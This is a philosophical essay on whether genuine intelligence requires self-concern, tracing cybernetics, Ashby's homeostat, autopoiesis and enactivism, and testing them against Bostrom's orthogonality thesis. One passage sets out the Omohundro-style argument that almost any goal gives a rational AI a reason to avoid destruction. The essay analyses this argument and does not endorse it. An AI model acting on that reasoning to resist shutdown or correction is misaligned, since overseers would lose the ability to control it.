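# Does genuine intelligence require self-concern? Autopoiesis, homeostasis and the goals of artificial agents

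## What the self-concern claim says

Researchers in artificial intelligence often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio objected that this definition leaves open whose goals they are. They held that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living organisms do. Their objection belongs to a family of views in biology, philosophy and AI research, according to which a system can really think or have goals only if it maintains itself and its own continuation matters to it.

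The view has some appeal. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) imagines an artificial agent that correctly recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time, in all sorts of surroundings, but never gets out of their way. It completes its task but seems to lack something that very simple animals have. Sims concludes that such tests are better evidence of the designers' intelligence than of the machine's. Whether the example supports the claim that all intelligence requires self-concern, or only illustrates how animals behave, depends on what the agent lacks.

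### Definitions

Self-maintenance is the activity by which a system preserves the conditions for its own existence. A cell maintains itself when it takes in nutrients and uses them to rebuild its membrane. Sims defines self-concern as a system's tendency, when disturbed, to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. A bacterium can have self-concern in this sense without worry, self-awareness, or any beliefs or desires about itself. In an ageing person, this tendency may weaken as the organs slowly lose their ability to return to viable states, even though the person cares about survival as much as ever.

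Homeostasis is the process of keeping an internal variable, such as temperature or charge, within a range by correcting deviations. The set point is the value or range to which the system returns the variable. If x is the current value and s is the set point, the regulator only has to act to shrink the distance |x − s|. The viability set contains every state the system can be in without ceasing to exist as that system. A human body keeps its core temperature near 37 °C and can survive deviations of a few degrees either way, so it normally starts correcting well before death threatens. Homeostasis alone doesn't guarantee this margin, because an engineer could build a regulator whose set point has no bearing on its own survival, or even one that steers itself out of its viability set.

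A further distinction concerns whom the activity is for. In *Organisms*, the philosopher of biology Nicholson (2013) separates intrinsic purpose, which arises from a system's own organisation, from extrinsic purpose, which a maker or user gives it. In an example he borrows from Peter McLaughlin, the pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner to work, which benefits its owner. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant, and the elephant is the final beneficiary. Nicholson considers this the most important difference between organisms and machines. A related practical difference is that somebody outside a machine has to notice when its parts wear out and replace them, whereas an organism does this for itself.

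### A thermostat, a robot and a bacterium

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches the heating on or off. It corrects errors, but the variable it regulates belongs to the room, and the householder chose the set point. If the room cools to 5 °C, the thermostat is not harmed. Its set point is unrelated to its viability set, so it regulates without maintaining itself, and its purpose is extrinsic.

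A delivery robot might break off its round when its battery falls below 20 per cent and drive to a charging dock. Here the regulated variable is internal, and the robot must keep its battery charged to go on working. This is a limited sort of self-maintenance, but an engineer chose the threshold, and a flat battery does not destroy the robot. Somebody can plug it in a week later and find it unchanged. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes energy and maintenance as "not goals in themselves" but prerequisites for pursuing goals. This description fits the robot, which recharges in order to deliver parcels. On Sims's account, the robot would also fall short of self-concern because it does not produce the materials and processes that let it go on looking for energy, as organisms do.

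The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning filaments called flagella. Turning them one way produces a fairly straight "run", and turning them the other way makes the cell "tumble" and point in a more or less random new direction. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) explain that the cell compares present with past concentrations of an attractant, runs while the concentration is rising and otherwise tumbles, so it follows a jagged path toward food. A small robot could copy this error correction, but the bacterium needs the food to keep existing. Egbert and colleagues characterise metabolism by a flow of matter, a flow of energy, and an organisation that ceases to exist if it goes without resources for long enough. A bacterium that stops metabolising for good falls apart and, unlike a robot that has been switched off, cannot be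 restarted.

Defenders of the self-concern view hold that goals first arise in self-maintaining systems such as bacteria. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, says that the continued existence of a self-maintaining network "defines what counts as success or failure", without any conscious intention. On this view, no designer has to specify which outcomes are good for a bacterium.

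The recharging robot is hard to classify because it shares some features with the cases on either side of it. Engineers could gradually make it more like the bacterium by giving it parts that wear out, sensors that detect the wear and an onboard workshop, and it is not obvious when the upkeep would start to be for the robot's own sake. Sims does not take a position on whether an artificial metabolism would be enough. Sims argues that a judgement made before anyone has built one would show only a commitment to intuitions formed before the evidence, whether or not those intuitions came from a bias in favour of biology.

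### The apparent conflict with the orthogonality thesis

Much thinking about advanced AI starts from the opposite assumption, that a machine's intelligence hardly limits what goals it might have. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis and holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about how to achieve goals. One of his examples is an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

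He grants that a very unintelligent system may have no room for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that anyone would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal.

If intelligence necessarily brought self-concern with it, and self-concern were a final goal, then a sand-counter that cares only about sand would be impossible above some level of intelligence. Bostrom expressly allows for agents of this type, which "place no final value whatever on their own survival". How much of the thesis would be lost depends on the strength of the link. If self-preservation had only to be one final goal among others, designers could still combine it with sand-counting, human welfare or any other goal. If it had to be the overriding goal, the range of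 possible aims would shrink to almost one.

This supposed link is easily confused with a different argument about survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates Steve Omohundro's 2008 version. A destroyed or disabled system makes no further progress toward almost any objective, so almost any objective gives a rational system a reason to avoid destruction. Bostrom accepts a form of this argument and treats it as a companion to orthogonality. In his account, the sand-counter protects itself so that it can keep counting. Self-concern theorists reverse the order of explanation and hold that other things get their value from survival.

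The difference matters for one of the standard examples. Man and Damasio, quoted by Sims, ask whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders so blindly that it endangers itself and can no longer carry out future orders. Perhaps it does not, but an obedient agent with a little foresight would look after itself in order to carry out those future orders, without needing a stake in its own existence. So although the example shows that carelessness can be stupid, it does not show that intelligence requires self-concern.

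### Three claims

What makes the conflict hard to assess is that writers on self-maintenance tend to assert several things together. At least three need separating:

1. Genuine intelligence requires self-maintenance.
2. Self-maintenance fixes what the system ultimately wants.
3. Designers cannot choose what such a system regulates.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) shows how easily these claims merge. Within a few sentences, it describes organisms as free of external programming and externally supplied goals, as setting their own agenda, and as autopoietic, meaning that they produce and maintain their own components. Organisms may have all of these properties without any one of them following from another. Accounts of enactivism, the school that grounds mind in the organisation of living things, combine the claims in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's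 *Enactivism* entry reports that enactivists regard cognition as autonomous in that it unfolds in ways that sustain it and that no outside party regulates or programs in advance. The first half of that description bears on claim (1) and the second on claim (3). *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life, defines life-like autonomy more narrowly, as contributing to one's own continued existence through one's own activity. This definition does not cover where an agent's other goals come from or who selected the variables it keeps in range.

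Claim (1) does not entail (2) or (3). Even if (1) is true and nothing thinks unless it keeps itself going, an engineer could build a thinking robot that makes its own parts out of raw material and disintegrates if it stops. The engineer chooses which internal variables the robot regulates and their set points. These variables are its temperature, its acidity, and its stock of a compound that it can replenish only by sorting its owner's recycling, so (3) is false of this robot. The engineer also gives it a planner that ranks outcomes by the number of sand grains counted and will sacrifice the body to finish the count if it must choose between them, so (2) is false of it too. Yet the robot maintains itself for as long as it thinks, which is all that (1) requires. Similarly, a mathematician has to breathe to prove theorems, but that need doesn't determine which theorems the mathematician tries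 to prove.

A defender of the self-concern view may answer that counting sand is the engineer's goal and that the robot's own goal is to persist. Sims would have grounds for saying so, since he holds that an organism organises all its other tasks around continued self-maintenance. Nicholson similarly writes that an organism's activity ultimately serves no purpose beyond maintaining its own organisation. But this answer adds (2) as a further premise. It may be a good premise, but it does not follow from (1) and needs its own argument.

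Living bacteria also seem to show this separation. Egbert and colleagues recount that in 1969 the biologist Julius Adler presented evidence that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot metabolise and does not approach others that it metabolises extensively. This suggests that the cell responds to how a chemical excites its receptors, whether or not the chemical helps sustain it. The finding does not hold for all bacteria. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops movement toward that attractant but not toward others. Researchers have also disputed part of Adler's result, as a later group saw *E. coli* approach glycerol, which he had found did not attract it.

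A defender of (2) could also reply that swimming toward a useless chemical might be an occasional side effect of a mechanism that generally helps the cell survive. According to *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a modelling study, receptors that work independently of the metabolism let a cell follow traces too faint to affect its metabolism, and such traces are often good signs of where more food lies. Even so, the need for upkeep would explain why the bacterium has its targets without determining what it pursues on a given occasion, and (2) would depend entirely on the word "ultimately".

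As for (3), Nicholson himself notes that people domesticate animals, cultivate plants and genetically modify organisms for human ends. In his view, these interventions add functions that serve the human users, but the organism's own purpose remains intrinsic. They show at least that people can alter a self-maintaining system, though not how far they can alter it.

### Competence, sense-making and consciousness

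The word "intelligence" in claim (1) is also ambiguous. The neuroscientist Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Intelligence in this sense is competence, measured by performance, and it does not matter where the goals come from. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, explicitly accept the consequence that an "uncaring" algorithm that does only what people instruct it to do could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They regard survival as one difficult, long-running goal among many that might require intelligence.

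Enactivists usually make a different claim, that cognition requires sense-making, which is the activity of evaluating encounters as good or bad for one's own continuation. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, states as the core idea of the approach that autonomous sense-making is necessary and sufficient for cognition. "Autonomous" here describes a system whose processes depend on one another and would run down outside it. By this definition, a bacterium swimming toward sugar is a cognitive system and a chess program is not, however well the program plays. The link between cognition and self-maintenance therefore holds largely because of how Thompson and others have defined cognition, and one can accept the definition without learning anything from it about how good the chess program might become.

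Consciousness is a separate concept. Seth follows Thomas Nagel in calling an organism conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. In an essay for general readers, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he describes intelligence as mainly about doing and consciousness as mostly about being. He thinks the two are plausibly independent, both logically and under the laws of nature, although some kinds of intelligence might in practice need consciousness. Sense-making does not by itself establish consciousness either. Thompson, who is strongly sympathetic to the idea that life and mind are continuous, distinguishes responding differently to what is good or bad for oneself from feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant, and he leaves open whether all organisms feel.

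So evidence about one of the three does not settle the other two. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level, which is strong evidence of competence but does not show that anything is good or bad for the program. Similarly, a bacterium's precarious metabolism is evidence of sense-making in the enactive sense, but not of an ability to plan a week ahead. Language models are the hardest case for keeping the three separate. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that enactivists must accept either that these models are sense-makers without a biological body or that linguistic competence does not need sense-making. It accepts the first option. Anyone who keeps the terms separate can still choose the second, but must then admit that self-maintenance is unnecessary for much of what people ordinarily call intelligence.

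Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about competence. An enactivist can accept it and still deny that a brilliant planner with no stake in its own existence has "cognition", because the planner would still be possible and could still do whatever its planning allows. To contradict Bostrom, the enactivist would have to show that planning fails without self-maintenance, and that anything that maintains itself must have its own survival as a final goal.

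## 1943 to 1991: from feedback machines to self-producing cells

The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, proposed that machines could have purposes without maintaining themselves. The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own developed partly in reply. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the difference between the present state and a goal.

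### Purpose as negative feedback

Wiener and Bigelow wrote up the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They proposed to study any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs, leaving its internal structure aside. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A clock doesn't qualify, because its movement tends toward no final condition, even though its makers had a purpose. Neither does a gun, which has a use but can be fired at random. They gave a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as an example of a machine that is "intrinsically purposeful".

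"Intrinsically" has a weaker meaning here than "intrinsic" has in Nicholson's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose. It means only that pursuing the target is part of how the torpedo works, regardless of who chose the target.

The torpedo differs from the gun in using negative feedback. At each moment, the error, which is the difference between the torpedo's present state and its goal, controls what it does next. Suppose its heading is e degrees off target and it turns back by g times the error, so that the next error is (1 − g)e. With g = 0.5, an error of 10° shrinks to 5° and then to 2.5°. With g = 2.5, the torpedo overshoots by more each time, and the error goes from 10° to −15° to 22.5°. Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised this second pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water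 to the mouth, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movements.

Their definition was not entirely consistent. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, since some signal from the goal has to direct it at some time. But they also counted some behaviour as purposeful even though it has no feedback during the act, such as the strike of a snake, which is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that the error controls as it unfolds. Teleology, or explanation by purposes, had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. The torpedo's pursuit avoids this difficulty because an error signal exists before the correction it produces.

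This definition of purpose does not involve survival. The better a torpedo corrects its errors, the more likely it is to hit its target and destroy itself. If having a purpose requires only negative feedback, then it does not require self-maintenance. The definition also leaves open where goals come from, because it applies equally to a target an admiral chose and to prey an animal needs to eat.

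### Ashby's homeostat

A torpedo works only if an engineer has connected its sensors to its rudder the right way round. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how an animal could arrive at the right connections without an engineer. His standard example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) was a kitten that at first stalks a fire or walks unconcernedly into it, and later sits just far enough away to be warm.

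Ashby, unlike Rosenblueth and colleagues, started from survival. He observed that some of an animal's variables matter to it far more than others. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury will soon kill him. Ashby called variables like blood pressure essential variables, and he counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them within physiological limits. The definition covers the liver, which releases glucose when blood glucose drops below about 0.07 per cent. Ashby extended it to houses and motor cars, whose roofs, windows and springs keep a person's temperature, dryness and stress on the bones within narrower ranges.

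He built the homeostat, a machine with four coupled units, to test his account of how such behaviour could arise.

1. Each unit carried a pivoted magnet and sent out a current proportional to the magnet's angle from its central position. The four angles were the variables that the machine regulated.
2. Each unit received the currents of the other three, which pushed its magnet to one side or the other. Settings on the inputs determined the direction and strength of each push.
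3. As the magnets moved, the currents changed, and this moved the magnets again. Under some settings all four came to rest at the centre and returned there after a disturbance. Under others they swung away from the centre faster and faster.
4. When a magnet reached about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch changed the settings of that unit. The switch went on stepping for as long as the magnet stayed outside the limit.
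5. Once a setting brought the magnets back inside their limits and kept them there, the switching stopped.

Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a printed table of random numbers rather than choosing them to suit the task. He called such a system ultrastable. A thermostat corrects errors in one fixed way, whereas an ultrastable system tries one way after another until it finds one that works. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) describes ultrastability as double feedback, with one loop between the organism and its surroundings and another from the essential variables to the parameters that govern behaviour.

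In a simplified version with two units, the first magnet is at angle x. The second magnet moves to angle hx, then pushes the first by u times that angle. The operator sets h by hand, and the stepping switch sets u. The next value of x is therefore (1 + uh)x, which shrinks toward zero only if uh is between −2 and 0. The limit is 45°, and the operator starts the first magnet at 10°.

| h (operator) | u (switch) | Successive angles of the first magnet | Outcome |
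|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10°, 15°, 22.5°, 33.8°, 50.6° | Crosses the limit, so the switch steps |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50.6°, 60.8° | Still outside, so the switch steps again |
| 1 | −0.5 | 60.8°, 30.4°, 15.2°, 7.6° | Settles, and the switch stays put |
| −1 | −0.5 | 10°, 15°, 22.5°, 33.8°, 50.6° | The operator has reversed h and nudged the magnet; it crosses the limit |
| −1 | 0.4 | 50.6°, 30.4°, 18.2°, 10.9° | Settles again |

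In the last row the switch has made u positive, which compensates for the operator's reversal of h. Ashby recorded this kind of compensation with two real units. He reversed the connection from the first to the second, the magnets ran past their limits, and the first new setting on the switch happened to reverse the return connection too. When he reversed the connection again, the machine needed three changes of setting to recover. In another trial he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of until the machine was finished. The homeostat lost its balance and moved to new settings that restored it. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because its new balance depended on the fibre.

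Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons in reverse. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep increasing the aeroplane's roll, whereas an ultrastable one would do so only until the roll crossed a limit, then try another setting. By Ashby's definition of trial and error, however, each new attempt is "only different" from the last and no more likely to succeed. The homeostat therefore regulates its internal state but has very little intelligence, and its competence depends on how many wrong settings it can tolerate.

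Ashby set the homeostat's limits himself. A magnet at 60° did the machine no harm, and 45° mattered only because the relay closed there. In an animal, he explained, the species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are, and natural selection shapes the mechanism that responds to them. The animal also has to change its behaviour before it reaches the lethal limit, or it will die before it learns anything.

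Under the heading "The control of aim", Ashby showed how easily someone could give an ultrastable system a different goal. Suppose the system keeps its own variables between 0 and 10, and it senses an outside quantity *a* through a device that transmits 5*a* − 20. The system will settle only when *a* is between 4 and 6, because 5 × 4 − 20 = 0 and 5 × 6 − 20 = 10. If someone alters the device to transmit 5*a* + 5, the system will hold *a* between −1 and 1. It now seeks 0 instead of 5, although its internal limits are the same. In Ashby's more practical example, a light-seeking machine fitted with a red filter seeks red places, and with a green filter it would seek green ones.

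An ultrastable system can therefore reach, by its own adjustments, a goal that somebody else controls. This is limited evidence against claim (3), that designers cannot choose what a self-maintaining system regulates, because the homeostat kept its magnets balanced but did not make or repair its parts. Later roboticists used Ashby's principle to try to build machines with their own purposes.

Ashby was less sure that survival is the measure of everything an organism does than his examples suggest. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, but said the question was not easily answered and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

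### Kant's natural purposes and Jonas's torpedo

Philosophers had contrasted organisms with machines long before cybernetics. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning roughly that it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree grows by turning what it absorbs into its own material, and its leaves and trunk depend on each other. One part of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch does not replace its missing parts or repair itself. Kant thought that human beings can make sense of organisms only by judging them as if they were organised for a purpose. He treated this judgment as a guide to investigation, and did not conclude from it that purposes are really at work in nature or that it explains how nature produces organisms.

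The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas dropped this caution. In a critique of cybernetics that he first published in 1953 and reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he accused Wiener and his colleagues of confusing two things, serving a purpose and having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it. Cyberneticists had explained pursuit by means of a sensor and a motor, and Jonas held that in an animal this leaves out the appetite or fear that makes it pursue anything. He traced appetite and fear to metabolism, and his argument runs as follows:

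1. A feedback machine exists whether or not it is running.
2. An organism has to keep going in order to exist.
3. Its existence is therefore something that its own activity achieves and that it can lose.
4. An organism is therefore concerned in existing, and its other purposes grow out of this concern.

The first three steps describe a difference that an outside observer could check, like the one between the switched-off delivery robot and the bacterium. But some seeds, bacterial spores and dried microscopic animals survive for long periods with almost no detectable metabolism, so "has to keep going" is true of them only over a whole life. The first premise is only about machines built so far, so it does not rule out one that would fall apart when it stopped.

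The larger gap is between the third and fourth steps, because precariousness alone does not amount to concern. A candle flame also exists only while it burns, and it even helps supply its own fuel by melting the wax, yet few people would say it is concerned about going out. Jonas drew the missing element from our own experience. He argued that a purely mathematical intellect, looking at an organism from outside, would see only particles passing through a changing shape, while we can see more because we are living bodies and know from within what it is to need food or fear injury.

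The argument is therefore partly an appeal to experience, and its strength depends on how far that experience extends. It is persuasive for a dog, which has a brain and behaves much as we do when hungry or frightened. For a bacterium, it rests on little more than our shared metabolism. Whether metabolism brings concern with it is the point in dispute, so the argument gives someone who thinks bacteria are mere chemistry no compelling reason to change their mind. Sims's definition of self-concern avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require feeling, but a tendency to return to viable states is much less than Jonas meant by concern.

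Jonas's opponents also appealed to human experience. Rosenblueth and colleagues based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. They observed that when we decide to drink, we select a purpose and our muscles follow without our choosing each contraction. They extended one part of this experience to other things, the guidance of movement by a goal, which a torpedo has, while Jonas extended the need that gives the movement its point. Even if he was right, he showed at most that the torpedo has no purpose of its own, which doesn't limit how intelligently a machine could serve the purposes of others.

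### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to say what distinguishes living things without relying on goal-directed feedback or inner concern. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, explains that scientific definitions of life usually list either its material ingredients or its typical activities, such as growth, metabolism and reproduction. While teaching medical students in Santiago, Maturana had found that he couldn't know when such a list was complete unless he already knew what a living system was.

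In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, a book built around a 1972 essay, Maturana and Varela (1980) defined an autopoietic (literally, self-producing) machine as a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, the components must continually regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the machine a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a cell, chemical reactions make enzymes and membrane molecules, the enzymes keep the reactions going, and the membrane keeps the network together.

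A car is not autopoietic, because its parts are made in factories by processes that have nothing to do with how it runs. A crystal is not autopoietic either, because it is defined by the arrangement of its components and involves no production. The definition leaves out reproduction, on the ground that a unit must exist before it can reproduce, so a mule, though usually sterile, is as much alive as a horse.

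The definition relies on a distinction between organisation and structure. A system's organisation is the set of relations among its components that makes it a system of a particular kind. Its structure is the actual components and all the relations between them. When a cell replaces the molecules of its membrane, its structure changes but its organisation stays the same. If the structure changes so much that the components no longer regenerate the network, the cell loses its organisation and dies, even if most of its molecules remain.

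Maturana and Varela described autopoietic machines as homeostatic machines that hold their own organisation constant. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos criticise the "Ashbyan interpretation", which likens such machines to Ashby's homeostat, because the two frameworks start from different and often incompatible assumptions. In their view, autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and intrinsic instability, whereas the homeostat would have stayed in one piece even if all its magnets had swung to the side and remained there.

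The difference affects who sets the limits. Ashby could have moved the homeostat's limit from 45° to 30° and left everything else alone. A designer could move the boundary of an autopoietic system's viability set only by altering the network or its surroundings, because the set consists of whatever changes the network can undergo while still regenerating itself. This constraint is mild, since a designer who could build such a network would presumably have many to choose from.

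Maturana and Varela rejected purpose, which is easy to forget because later writers changed this part of the theory. In his introduction to the book, Maturana called notions of purpose, function and goal "unnecessary and misleading" for characterising living systems. To say what something is for, an observer has to relate it to a wider context. The use that people have for a machine is likewise part of their description of it, not part of its organisation. This view excludes both the purpose that Rosenblueth and colleagues attributed to the torpedo and the purposes that Jonas attributed to organisms.

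Maturana and Varela write that autopoietic machines "subordinate all changes to the maintenance of their own organization". This follows from the definition of autopoiesis alone, so it neither brings purpose back into the theory nor establishes claim (2), that self-maintenance fixes what a system ultimately wants. A system that underwent changes incompatible with its autopoiesis would no longer be autopoietic, just as a bachelor who marries is no longer a bachelor, whether or not he wanted to stay single. Deriving an organism's ultimate goal from autopoiesis therefore requires adding something that the original theory deliberately left out.

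The theory also defines the organisation of living things without reference to particular materials. Maturana and Varela held that a machine's components need certain properties to enter into the right relations, but that their nature is otherwise "irrelevant and can be any". Proteins and lipids are one way to realise autopoiesis, and the definition allows engineers to find others. Maturana and Varela did require living systems to be autopoietic in physical space, so the definition does not count every abstract network as alive.

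The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who wrote a preface to the essay, argued that many social institutions seem to meet this general definition and that any institution that does is necessarily alive. He conceded that this "certainly sounds odd". Bich and Arnellos resist such readings by stressing materiality, holding that only some kinds of domain can support the transformations that autopoiesis needs. If they are right, fewer materials are suitable than the original wording suggests. Suitability would still depend on what the materials can do, so this restriction would not by itself exclude artificial systems.

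The theory's best-known thesis is Maturana's claim that "living as a process is a process of cognition". It grew out of his work on colour vision in pigeons, which he had tried and failed to explain by matching the activity of retinal cells with the colours of objects. Lights of quite different composition can give the same colour experience. He and his colleagues had more success when they matched the retina's activity with the colours that people report seeing. He concluded that outside events only trigger changes in the nervous system, while the system's own structure determines what the changes are. On this view, explaining how an animal knows its world means explaining how it came to have a structure that lets it operate adequately there. Maturana equated living with cognition because every living thing has such a structure for as long as it lives.

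The thesis makes self-maintenance sufficient for cognition by broadening "cognition" to include whatever a cell does to stay alive. Like the enactivists' later definition, it therefore leaves open whether a machine needs to maintain itself in order to plan or prove theorems.

### The simulated cell of 1974

The first account of autopoiesis in English came with a working model. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presented a computer simulation of what they called a minimal case of autopoietic organisation. It takes place on a two-dimensional grid where particles move about at random, and it has a handful of rules:

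- A catalyst turns nearby particles of substrate, the raw material, into links.
- Links can bond to one another and form chains.
- Links decay after a time, whether they are free or part of a chain.
- Substrate passes easily through a chain, free links hardly ever do, and the catalyst cannot pass at all.

Because links form near the catalyst, chains tend to form there too, and occasionally one closes into a loop around the catalyst. The loop acts as a membrane that lets substrate in. The catalyst converts the substrate into links, which accumulate inside because they can hardly get out. When a link in the membrane decays, a free link may drift into the gap and bond with the loose ends on either side. The membrane keeps the catalyst and the links together, and their reactions produce the links that repair the membrane. If gaps open faster than free links can fill them, the catalyst escapes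 and the cell disintegrates.

The model makes the definition concrete but does not satisfy a strict reading of it. The simulated cell makes its own boundary, but the programmers supply the catalyst at the start, and no process in the network produces it.

The model's published rules were also incomplete. When Barry McMullin set out to reprogram the model in the 1990s to re-examine its behaviour, he found significant discrepancies between the original algorithm and the results published with it (McMullin 1997). McMullin and Varela (1997) then reported that the self-repairing cell depends on an interaction missing from the 1974 description, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. It prevents free links close to an existing chain from bonding. Without it, links inside the membrane tend to bond with one another into stiff chains, leaving few free to fill a gap. McMullin and Varela recovered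 the rule only by examining unpublished source code for an early version of the program. With the rule in place, their new model produced cells that form and persist.

So the 1974 result stands, though for over twenty years nobody could have reproduced it from the paper alone. In this case, self-maintenance appeared only under a rule, written by the programmers, that kept repair material available. This weakens the impression, which the model easily gives, that self-maintenance appears almost by itself once there is production, bonding and decay. No designer inside the simulated cell steers the links into place, but the cell can mend itself because of how the programmers chose to make links behave.

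Chemists have also looked for minimal autopoietic systems outside the computer. In 1992 Pier Luigi Luisi's group produced reverse micelles, tiny droplets of water enclosed by soap-like molecules in an oily liquid, in which a reaction inside the droplet makes more of the enclosing molecules. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, welcomed this as a way to implement a minimal autopoietic system. He held that simulations could help a theory of life but could never be alive.

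### Varela's turn to meaning

By 1991 Varela had started to ask what self-production implies for an organism's relation to its surroundings. He gave a full statement in *Patterns of Life*, which began as a 1993 conference address and includes ideas he had partly published in 1991. He argued that an organism first forms itself into a unit through processes that produce one another in a circle. This unit then provides a point of reference from which encounters with other things matter or do not. He used "environment" for the surroundings as a physicist would describe them, and "world" for the surroundings as they are for the organism.

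Varela's example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. A chemist can describe the sugar's concentration and its effects on the cell membrane without mentioning food. In his view, sucrose becomes food only when a bacterium swims up the gradient and uses the molecule to sustain itself. The same molecules have no relevance to a rock in the solution. The organism thus adds a significance that the physical encounter lacks, though it can do so only because of sugar's chemical properties.

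According to Varela, the organism always adds this significance in response to a breakdown in its self-production, which may be as small as a change in the concentration of some substance in the cell or as large as a tear in the membrane. After each breakdown, the organism acts on what is missing so that its identity can continue. An observer sees this unending activity as cognition. Varela's account thus included something like Jonas's concern without mentioning feeling or experience.

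His own illustration probably does not fit the account well. He cites membrane repair in the 1974 model as a breakdown that triggers an action, but the simulated catalyst makes links at random and does not speed up when there is a hole to fill. The only response to a break is that its loose ends can bond to a passing link. The homeostat, by contrast, registered that a limit had been crossed and changed its behaviour as a result. A cell that just happens to have spare parts nearby does not evaluate its situation. To address this gap, Di Paolo later proposed adaptivity, the capacity to detect a drift toward the edge of the viability set and act against it.

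The bacterium is a better illustration, but it too raises a problem. *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals that it cannot metabolise. By Varela's test these are not food, yet the cell treats them as worth approaching. Either they have a significance that does not come from the cell's self-production, or the cell is mistaken about them. The second answer seems the natural one, but calling this a mistake assumes that the cell's behaviour is supposed to achieve something, which brings back the notion of purpose that Maturana and Varela had excluded.

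Varela foresaw that his account might be read as teleological and tried to prevent this. After writing that the organism acts on what is missing "so that identity might be maintained", he insisted that "no teleology is implied" by "so that", which in his view expresses only the circular logic of self-production. Within five years he had changed his mind and was arguing, drawing on Kant and Jonas, that organisms do have purposes.

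## 1991 to 2016: the argument from self-production to caring

Varela set out his new view in *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002), a paper with Andreas Weber that appeared after Varela's death. Weber and Varela held that Jonas had understood what is special about organisms but lacked a scientific theory of how matter could produce and organise itself. They thought autopoiesis was that theory, and that anyone who accepts it should also accept that even a single cell has purposes of its own.

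Weber and Varela present the connection between self-production and purpose almost as a single fact, but it involves at least four steps:

1. An autopoietic system exists only because its own activity keeps producing it. This sets a norm, by which whatever keeps the production going is good for the system and whatever stops it is bad.
2. The system evaluates its encounters by this norm. A bacterium approaches sugar and swims away from a repellent.
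3. The system therefore has a point of view, from which its physical surroundings become a meaningful world.
4. From this point of view, it cares about continuing. Weber and Varela define subjectivity as "the absolute interest the organism takes in his continued existence".

The first step is fairly safe if "good for" has the weak sense in which rain is good for a lawn. The second is a much stronger claim, because something can be bad for a system that doesn't evaluate it. For example, carbon monoxide is bad for people because it stops their blood from carrying enough oxygen, but it has no smell and people can breathe it in without reacting.

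Weber and Varela leave little room for this gap. They write that only what influences an organism's steady state is real for it, and that all its contact with the world therefore has value. By that standard, someone who dies of carbon monoxide poisoning while asleep has evaluated the gas. Step 2 is then true, but only because "evaluate" has lost most of its meaning, and the point of view in step 3 is a very minimal one.

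Weber and Varela also adopt Jonas's appeal to our own experience, which has the same weakness when applied to bacteria. A biochemist can describe the circuit of metabolism and membrane entirely from outside. Weber and Varela are right that such a description doesn't rule out a point of view within the cell, but it doesn't establish one either.

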